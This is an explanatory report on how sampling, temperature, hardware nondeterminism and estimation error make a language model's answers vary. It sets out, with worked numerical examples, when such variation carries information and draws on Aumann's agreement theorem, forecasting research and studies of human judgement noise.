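# Telling informative disagreement from sampling noise in model outputs

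## Why a model answers the same question in different ways

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model may give different answers when asked the same question several times, sometimes differing only in wording and sometimes in substance. When two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, the patient learns something, because the doctors have probably seen different evidence or understood the question differently. Two answers from one model come from the same training and the same prompt, and a random number alone can make them differ. Yet researchers routinely treat such differences as a sign that the model is guessing, and they are often right. Telling chance differences from signs of guessing requires first understanding how a model produces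 an answer.

### From a prompt to a random answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps that produce each new token. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Separate software, called the decoder, then picks a token, ordinarily at random in proportion to the probabilities.

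Suppose the next token can be one of only three, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The decoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments of those lengths, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. For example, 0.72 would give the second token, whose segment runs from 0.6 to 0.9. The decoder adds that token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next one, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

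All the intended randomness in a model's output comes from the step that picks each token. Given the same text and the same numerical conditions, the network computes the same probabilities for the next token every time. But each token depends on the text before it, so one different token early on can lead to a different answer. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in the Hanna-Barbera cartoons based on *The Addams Family*. The model correctly answered John Astin when the decoder always took the most likely token, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy when the decoder drew tokens at random.

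Since every token is a random draw, the whole answer is one too. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, represent the possible texts as a tree in which each branch is a token with its probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that exact text. Several paths can lead to the same answer, and adding their probabilities gives the probability of that answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Scotland opens with "The capital is" 70% of the time and "It is" 30% of the time. It then names Edinburgh with probability 0.9 after the first opening and 0.8 after the second, and Glasgow otherwise. The total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87 for Edinburgh and 0.13 for Glasgow.

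Those two totals are the model's *answer distribution* for the prompt, meaning the probability that it gives each distinct answer at fixed settings. The section on semantic entropy covers how to decide which differently worded texts count as the same answer. One complete answer drawn from the distribution is a *sample*. When a model writes pages of reasoning before it answers, the probability of each answer is a sum over more paths than anyone could list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of only twenty tokens. The answer distribution is therefore a definite fact about the model, but researchers usually can't compute it and have to estimate it from samples.

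### Spread and estimation error

The *spread* of an answer distribution is how far it is from putting all the probability on one answer. A common measure is entropy, the sum of each answer's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. For a one-token answer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, and three equally likely answers give 1.10, the maximum for three answers. A simpler measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. Here it is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is different from the share of the most common answer, 0.6.

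A finite batch of samples only approximates the model's answer distribution. In the example, the expected split of ten samples is six, three and one, but only about one batch in ten splits exactly that way. About 8% of batches of five are unanimous, and an observer who saw only one of those would find no spread, even though the model's answers vary. The difference between the true answer distribution and the one observed in a finite number of samples is called *estimation error*. Drawing more samples reduces this error but doesn't change the spread, so after ten thousand draws the model still has a 30% chance of giving the second answer.

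The term "sampling noise" is used for both things, which causes confusion. Taparia and colleagues use it for the randomness of decoding, which is a source of spread, whereas a statistician would normally mean estimation error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a further distinction between prediction noise, which comes from different answers to one question, and data noise, which arises because a test contains only some of the questions it might have contained. Averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Suppose two models never vary their answers to a question, and one gets 50 out of 100 questions right while the other gets 52. This isn't enough to conclude that the second is better, because either score could easily move by five points on 100 new questions.

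Larger batches will bring two batches from the same model together if they disagree because of estimation error, but if samples within a batch disagree because the model's answers vary, a larger batch will only confirm that variation. Even a perfect estimate of the answer distribution describes the model, not the subject of the question. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) queried a model repeatedly for facts about foods. They note that their samples all share the model's systematic mistakes, so close agreement among them does not guarantee accuracy.

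### What the temperature setting changes

The spread depends on the decoder's settings as well as on the model. The most important setting is the temperature, a number T by which the software divides every score before applying softmax. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divided by their sum, 0.46, to give about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

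| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy (nats) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 0.37 |

The model knows exactly as much in every row. A figure for entropy or agreement therefore means little unless the temperature comes with it.

Temperature never changes which answer is most likely when answers are one token long, but it can when they are longer. Suppose a model has three possible openings, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that the first always leads to answer X while the other two always lead to answer Y. At temperature 1, Y is more common, with probability 0.6. At temperature 0.25, the first opening's probability rises to 0.61, so X is more common. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that choosing a temperature in effect means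 using a different language model, which is a fair description for answers longer than one token.

Many systems also use nucleus sampling, or "top-p". The decoder keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a set total, and discards the rest. With a total of 0.9, the running example keeps its first two tokens, rescaled to 0.67 and 0.33. The third answer can no longer be sampled, so taking more samples would not show that the model had given it any probability.

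### Differences that remain at temperature zero

The temperature formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so at that setting software takes the most likely token at every step. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw and should give the same text every time, but on real servers it often does not. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which a large Qwen model from Alibaba was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

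A model can answer the same question differently because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Usually this has no visible effect, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run with the same question.

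Yuan and colleagues also measured how this affects test scores. Across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. Yuan and colleagues attributed the varying order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputed that explanation because it had repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor with identical results. It blamed changes in batch size instead. The results of Yuan and colleagues fit that account well enough, since they deliberately varied batch size and hardware.

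Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it noticeably shifts token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but barely changes those near 0 or 1. Some of the measured spread in a model's answers therefore comes from rounding, and Yuan and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore this risk overstating the model's own uncertainty. Engineers can remove much of this variation by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such routines, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out identical, though in a separate speed test the routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the software that runs models on servers has begun to include these routines.

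### Checking a confidence score against the truth

Researchers who want to use spread as a warning turn it into a score, for example by taking the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then need to check the score against questions with known answers. One check is whether the score is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Four in five of the answers at 0.8, for instance, should be correct. Changing the temperature can upset calibration. Suppose the most common answer is right 60% of the time on questions like the running example. The score is then calibrated at temperature 1, where it is 0.6, overconfident at temperature 0.5, where it is 0.78, and underconfident at temperature 2, where it is 0.47.

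The other usual measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, not their size. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Taparia and colleagues sampled five answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B to each of a set of trivia questions and used their entropy as the uncertainty score. The AUROC was 0.731, so the wrong answer had the higher entropy in roughly 73% of such pairs. A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every right answer had a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the AUROC would be 1, even though every answer with 0.98 confidence was wrong.

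### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature describes all this with two older terms, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which literally mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge" (Bickford Smith and colleagues, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024). In the standard account, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) lays out, more knowledge would remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A weather forecaster who is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50% has aleatoric uncertainty about the rain. If she puts the chance at 20% but has little faith in that figure because she lacks data, her doubt about the figure is epistemic.

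Papers on language models use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in incompatible ways. Hamidieh and colleagues call a model's own variation across samples aleatoric, and keep "epistemic" for disagreement between different models. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution over answers, and epistemic uncertainty as the model's divergence from that distribution. The entropy is zero for "Which hormone does a person with type 1 diabetes lack?" because only insulin is correct. It is above zero for "Which medication should a person with type 2 diabetes take?" because metformin is one of several correct answers, some likelier than others.

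The two definitions give different values for the running example, in which a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the definition that Hamidieh and colleagues use, if two answers count as similar only when they match, the aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the agreement rate, or 0.54, for any question. Under the other definition, the values depend on the question. If only the first answer is correct, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. If the true answers are themselves distributed as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.90 nats and the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

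The difficulty of separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty predates language models. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two: an event that always happens, or one that never does. Some definitions give this learner the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty because the two hypotheses disagree completely, while others give it nearly the least because only two hypotheses remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue convincingly that researchers care about more than two quantities, so the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover them all. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction altogether.

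To avoid the clash, the rest of this report uses plainer words. *Spread* refers only to a model's answer distribution at given settings. *Ambiguity* means that a question has several defensible answers or readings, and a *knowledge gap* means that the model lacks a fact or skill that would settle the question. Either can widen the spread, but doesn't always. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often respond to an underspecified question by picking one arbitrary reading and answering it with apparent confidence.

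## What makes a disagreement informative

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge between them. If two doctors keep disagreeing, for example, at least one of the theorem's premises must be false, and a patient can learn something by finding out which.

### When people cannot agree to disagree

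The theorem concerns two people's probabilities for the same event, and it has three premises:

- The two people have the same *prior*, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence.
- Each of them has updated that prior on private evidence by the rules of probability, which gives a *posterior*.
- The posteriors are *common knowledge*: each person knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

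The conclusion is that the two posteriors are equal, even if the evidence behind them is quite different and neither person ever describes it.

The proof starts with a list of every state of the world that is still possible given the common knowledge. The first person's evidence divides this list into groups, according to what that person would have observed in each state. Because the first person's posterior for the event is common knowledge, it must equal the same figure, q, in every group, so the event's probability over the whole list is also q. By the same reasoning, the second person's posterior equals the event's probability over the whole list. Under a shared prior the event has only one such probability, so the two posteriors are the same.

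Aumann illustrates this with two people who think every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads and a tail also give 2/3, so they can no longer tell from the figure how much evidence the other has, and each may give more weight to their own tosses. They then announce revised figures, learn a little from those and revise again, until the figures agree.

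Common knowledge requires more than two people knowing each other's posteriors. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, in which an event happens in states 1 and 4. The first person learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second learns only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, the first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. These posteriors can still differ because they are not common knowledge. The second person cannot rule out state 3, where the first would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1. Announcing the posteriors ends the disagreement. Once the second person announces 1/3, both know that the state is not 4. In state 3, the first person would now be sure that the event had not happened, so when the first person repeats 1/2, the second rules out state 3 and moves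 to 1/2 too.

The common prior is the easiest premise to doubt, since the rules of probability fix how to update a prior but not which one to start from. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities. But he thought such disagreement could also arise because each person may suspect the other of systematic biases in reaching a posterior, of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. The proof also relies on assumptions that the theorem does not state, for instance that each person knows the other's prior and that both have updated only on things that are true.

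The theorem also assumes that both people have the same event in mind. If one doctor takes "Is this patient at risk?" to mean this year and another takes it to mean over a lifetime, their different estimates do not conflict. A lasting disagreement between careful people therefore probably comes from different priors, evidence they have not fully shared, errors in reasoning, or different readings of the question, rather than from chance.

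Agreement is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because people can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, two people each see a different one, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, and sharing their estimates won't change them, although sharing what they saw would tell them whether the coins match.

### Two experts

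A second answer is *informative* to an observer who has heard the first if it changes the probability of the truth. In symbols, P(T | A₁, A₂) differs from P(T | A₁), where A₁ and A₂ are the two answers and T is a possible true answer. T can also stand for a fact about the question, such as whether it has two defensible readings. Whether an answer is informative depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who has examined all of two experts' evidence, and can weigh it as well as they can, learns nothing more from their verdicts.

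Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and two experts with independent evidence are each right 80% of the time. If the first answers yes, the odds of yes are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second also answers yes, the odds multiply by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second answers no, the odds fall by the same factor, back to 50%. Either way, the second answer is informative. The second expert agrees with the first 68% of the time, so the expected probability of yes after the second answer is 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, the same as before it, as it should be.

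This depends on the experts' errors being independent. If the second expert always repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. If the second expert copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, agreement raises the probability only to about 86%. Disagreement still lowers it to 50%, because an expert who disagrees cannot have been copying.

### Two samples from one model

Now replace the experts with samples from a model, and suppose the observer already knows that the model answers yes to the question with probability 0.8 and no with probability 0.2. This 0.8 is only how often the model says yes to this one question, whereas the experts' 80% is a track record, which connects their answers with the truth.

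To connect the answer distribution with the truth, the observer also needs the model's track record. Suppose the model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and that when it splits this way, its more common answer is right 70% of the time. The probability that "yes" is correct is then 70% before anyone draws a sample, and it stays at 70% after a first sample of "yes" and after a second sample of "no". Once the distribution is fixed, the sampled answer depends only on the decoder's random numbers, which have no connection with the truth. If T is the correct answer, D is the answer distribution, and S₁ and S₂ are samples, then P(T | D, S₁, S₂) = P(T | D).

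Samples are useful only because, in practice, observers don't know the distribution. Suppose that on two-thirds of yes-or-no questions a model always gives the same answer, which is right 95% of the time. On the other third it splits evenly, and either answer is equally likely to be right. A single sample is then right 80% of the time, just like one of the experts. If two samples disagree, the model must split evenly on that question, so the probability that the first answer is right falls to 50%, again as with the experts. Samples differ from experts when the answers agree.

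| Answers, all in agreement | Probability of being right: independent experts | Probability of being right: samples from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.95 |

Agreement among ten experts brings the odds that an answer is right to about a million to one, while no number of agreeing samples from the model takes the observer past 95%. By the tenth sample, the observer is nearly certain that the model always gives this answer. The remaining doubt is the chance of a *unanimous error*, a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample, which more samples cannot uncover. The example assumes that a steady answer is more likely to be right than an unsteady one, which researchers have to establish by experiment.

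### Arguments that a reader can check

The rule that samples inform only by revealing the distribution seems to fail when they contain more than a bare answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,051 is prime, and 99 samples are "yes" while one is "no, it equals 83 × 97". A reader can confirm that the "no" is right by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing the distribution.

Strictly speaking, the rule still holds, because probability theory describes reasoners who have already worked out every consequence of what they know. Such a reasoner would know whether 8,051 is prime before drawing any samples, since the answer follows from arithmetic alone. Real readers find it hard to factor the number but easy to multiply the factors, so a sample that contains the factors saves them the hard part. Their new confidence comes from their own check, and the same two numbers would be just as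 convincing if they had come from a lottery machine. This resembles the errors in reasoning that Aumann allowed for, in that two people with the same facts can disagree because one has worked out more of the consequences.

The better the check, the more such a sample helps. Suppose a reader accepts 95% of the arguments for right answers and 10% of the arguments for wrong ones. An argument that passes multiplies the odds that its answer is right by 9.5. If wrong arguments pass as often as right ones, the odds don't change, and the argument adds nothing to the bare answer. A long proof that a reader merely finds plausible may be much closer to this case than to the factors of 8,051.

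### Runs that fetch different documents

A model that can search the web may retrieve different pages in different runs. It then continues from different texts, so the final answers are no longer two samples for the same prompt. They may differ because only one run found the relevant fact, which makes the runs more like two experts with different information.

Disagreement between forecasts is informative when it is related to the outcome. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no other information, the right forecast is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will forecast 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one will also forecast 0.5 half the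 time and 0 the other half. Both sets of forecasts have a variance of 0.0625, but only the informed forecaster's vary with the outcome (the covariance is also 0.0625).

A run that retrieves a relevant page is like the forecaster who heard about the first toss, while one that retrieves a page about someone else with the same name is like the forecaster who heard about an unrelated toss. An observer can't tell the two apart from the variation in the answers, and has to read the pages or check the answers against outcomes.

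### How much of human judgement is noise

Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model on the same idea. In their model, an event happens if the sum of all the evidence for and against it, including evidence that has yet to appear, is positive. Each forecaster has an impression of this total. *Bias* is how far the impression is off on average. *Information* is the covariance between the impression and the true total, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. *Noise* is the remaining variance in the impression.

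They applied the model to a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. In forecasts made 30 days before a question closed, untrained individuals had an information score of 0.32 and a noise score of 1.02, so only about a quarter of the variance in their impressions was related to what happened. "Superforecasters", the top 2% from earlier years working in teams, had an information score of 0.60 and a noise score of 0.28. Training individuals in probability cut their noise from 0.91 to 0.70 and left their information at 0.34, although the training was designed to reduce bias.

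Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all the noise would cut the forecasters' squared error by about half, and removing all the bias would cut it by about a quarter. These figures depend on their statistical model, and they acknowledge that some of what they count as noise could be systematic effects that the model leaves out. In a follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), they found that simply averaging forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also reduced bias and made better use of information.

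In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the word more broadly, for unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. They recommend measuring it with a "noise audit", in which a company gives several employees the same case and compares their answers. Nesterak reports in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that executives at one insurance company expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%. An audit is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but without them it can't show how much of the variation is related to the truth. The underwriters all saw the same file, but some may have learned more than others from earlier cases.

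The book divides this variation into parts. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a 2024 paper that applies the book to cancer treatment, gives the square of total noise as the sum of the squares of *level noise* and *pattern noise*. In its examples, level noise is one oncologist consistently marking larger areas for radiation than another, and pattern noise is oncologists responding differently to particular types of tumour. Pattern noise includes *occasion noise*, which comes from passing causes such as tiredness. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Variation among repeated samples from one model at fixed settings corresponds only to occasion noise. Stable differences of level or pattern appear only when someone compares different models.

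### A second guess from the same person

Asking one person twice is the closest human equivalent to sampling a model twice. In 2008 the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a mean squared error of 555 for first guesses, 638 for second guesses and 508 for the average of the two. Among people who made their second guess three weeks later, averaging reduced the error from 542 for first guesses to 447.

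Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with preregistered methods. Averaging again reduced the error, from 589 to 541 for students who guessed twice in one sitting and from 517 to 467 for those who waited three weeks. This time, waiting made no real difference to the gain over the first guess, though it did increase the gain over the second. The benefit of averaging looks solid, more so than the benefit of waiting.

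Averaging in a guess from another person helps much more than averaging in another guess from the same person. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, studied 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors estimated how many small objects were in a large transparent container. Many people entered more than once. After removing the effect of learning between guesses, they calculated that averaging an infinite number of guesses from one person would be about as good as averaging the guesses of one and a half people.

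The reason is that each guess contains an error everybody shares, a stable personal error, and a random error that changes with each guess. Averaging a person's own guesses removes only the random error. Averaging across people also removes the personal error, but not the shared one. In the casino data, the personal errors had about twice the variance of the random ones, which gives the figure of 1 + 1/2 people. Averaging numerical answers from a single model has the same limit, because it removes the randomness of decoding but not the errors that come from training.

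The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they were made together and about 0.5 when they were made several weeks apart, and averaging helped more in the second case. Between guesses, people forget how they reached the first one and may talk to others. But the players chose when to guess again, so the delay may not have caused the lower correlation. Waiting doesn't make samples from a model with fixed weights less alike, because with the same prompt and settings, a sample drawn next month comes from the same answer distribution as one drawn today.

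### Stable differences between people

Variation between people can look random because nobody has recorded who gave which answer. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to published biomedical papers on a three-point scale. In its simplest analysis, differences in how generous the experts were explained 26% of the variance in ratings, differences between the papers explained 18%, and most of the rest looked like chance.

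The researchers then used the tags that experts attach to papers, such as "New Finding" and "Good for Teaching", in a model that allowed each expert to value these qualities differently. Differences between experts now explained 61% of the variance, while papers and journals together explained 7%. When the researchers shuffled the tag data, the share due to individual values fell from 49% to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility does not explain the original 49%.

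Even so, 61% may overstate how differently the experts would judge the same qualities. The experts chose the tags themselves, so some of the difference may come from how they use tags. They also chose which papers to review, mostly good ones, which reduces the variation between papers. The simpler comparison, 26% against 18%, avoids the problem with the tags, and the experts still account for more of the variation than the papers do.

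Similar patterns appear among annotators, the people who label examples for training and testing language software. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), and who explained each choice. Their agreement was moderate, scoring between 0.31 and 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" more often. A program trained to recognise the annotators identified the right one 57% of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. With 50 examples from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. The program relied partly on writing style, such as the length of the explanations, so the result is better evidence of stable habits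 than of stable opinions.

An observer who knows an annotator's stable habits can learn more from a disagreement, even though a habit is not in itself information about the truth. Suppose one annotator chooses "neutral" for 90% of the pairs that really are neutral and 60% of the others, while a stricter annotator does so for 90% and 10%. Assume their errors are independent. A "neutral" label from the first annotator multiplies the odds that the pair is neutral by only 1.5, while one from the stricter annotator multiplies them by 9. If the first chooses "neutral" and the stricter one does not, the odds fall to a sixth of what they were, but an observer who doesn't know which annotator is which sees only a tie.

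This calculation assumes that each pair has a correct label, but many labelling tasks have none. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places tasks on a scale. Tasks like counting how often a name appears in a document are at one end, where a disagreement means that someone has miscounted. Tasks like identifying sexist language are at the other end, where people draw on their own experience and beliefs, so their disagreement is information about them. Classifying images falls in between, because some images are ambiguous. Carelessness adds noise at every point on the scale, and Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds and short tasks to reduce it.

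They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In a case they recount, researchers classifying violence on television worked so hard to make their annotators agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would share that verdict, even though the annotators agreed closely.

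## How much disagreement chance alone produces

Suppose a user asks a model the same yes-or-no question ten times on Monday and ten times on Tuesday, and gets eight "yes" answers on Monday but only five on Tuesday. Two batches from an unchanged model can also differ by chance, so the user has good reason to suspect that the company changed the model overnight only if chance rarely produces a difference this large.

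### What a small batch can miss

The *standard error* of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For a true share p and N samples it is √(p(1 − p)/N), so if a model says yes 60% of the time, the share of yes in ten samples has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 0.15. The gap between two such batches has a larger standard error, about 0.22, because both shares contain sampling error. An unchanged model produces a gap of 0.3 or more about a quarter of the time, so a drop from eight yeses to five is weak evidence that the model changed. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and reducing it to 0.05 for a single batch takes about 100.

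A small batch can also miss an answer. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, ten samples all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once requires 29 samples, and an answer the model gives 1% of the time requires 299. A model that gives its main answer 74% of the time will still give that same answer in all ten samples about 5% of the time.

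The formula for the standard error is no help here. With ten identical answers, it gives √(1 × 0/10) = 0, as if the batch had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars of this kind are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies such formulas for large samples.)

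Estimation error also makes confidence scores worse. With two samples, the share of the most common answer can only be 0.5 or 1, so the score cannot distinguish a model that is nearly certain of an answer from one that only slightly favors it. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, used this share as a confidence score for three reasoning models. On mathematics questions, its AUROC rose from 0.706 with two samples to 0.794 with eight. The models and questions were the same, so the gain came from using more samples to estimate each answer distribution.

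### Why estimated entropy is too low

Observed shares are right on average, but putting them directly into the entropy formula gives estimates that are too low on average. The running example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.90 nats, but the estimate averages 0.78 for batches of ten and 0.67 for batches of five.

Entropy estimated from N samples is too low on average because the curve −p ln p bends downwards, so random errors in p lower its average value. The bias from one answer is approximately half the product of the curve's second derivative, −1/p, and the variance of the observed share, p(1 − p)/N, which is −(1 − p)/2N. Because the probabilities sum to one, adding this up over K possible answers gives −(K − 1)/2N. For three answers, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.1 nats with ten samples and 0.2 with five, close to the actual 0.11 and 0.23.

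The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/2N back to the estimate. Researchers rarely know K, the number of possible answers, so they usually substitute the number of distinct answers they have seen. A unanimous batch then gets no correction. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, showed that estimates can remain badly biased even after correction when there are few samples relative to possible answers, and that the usual error bars then greatly understate the error. If a model has 1,000 equally likely answers, the entropy is 6.9 nats, but five samples cannot give an estimate above about 1.6, and a correction based on the answers seen adds at most 0.4.

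Correcting the bias does not reduce random variation from batch to batch. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimated entropy from five samples at each step of a model's reasoning, to see whether it fell steadily. In 79 chains of reasoning it did not, and the smallest rise was 0.12 nats, which, according to the paper, was too large for the correction to reverse. But chance could still have produced some of the rises, because a single sample that differs from the other four moves the estimate from 0 to 0.50 nats.

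The downward bias in entropy estimates matters most when researchers subtract one entropy from another. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) repeated a study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is related to the adjectives that describe it. It measured the association as the entropy of one variable minus its entropy once the other is known. The second entropy is estimated from smaller groups of data, so it tends to be underestimated by more, which inflates the difference. With a better estimator, the association in Italian fell from 20% of its possible maximum to 11%, although five of the seven languages still showed a statistically detectable association. The same bias can inflate estimates of disagreement between models when researchers measure it as the entropy of the models' pooled answers minus the average entropy of each model's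 own answers.

The agreement rate avoids the problem as long as no sample is paired with itself. A batch that splits six, three and one has 18 matching pairs out of 45, a rate of 0.40, and the average rate over many batches converges to the true value of 0.46. The section on semantic entropy covers estimators designed for that method.

### The permutation test

Suppose a researcher rewords a prompt and wants to know whether this changed the answers. The original prompt gave eight "yes" answers in ten samples, and the new one gave four. A permutation test finds out how often chance would produce such a gap:

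1. Pool the twenty answers, twelve of which are "yes".
2. Shuffle them, deal them into two groups of ten, and record the gap between the groups.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the original one.

If the rewording made no difference, the labels "original" and "reworded" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the answers between them was equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this property exchangeability and derives the test's validity from it. Here, 17% of the possible divisions give a gap of at least 40 percentage points. This fraction is the *p-value*, and by convention researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. So 80% against 40% is not significant with ten samples each, but with twenty samples each, the same percentages give a p-value of about 2%.

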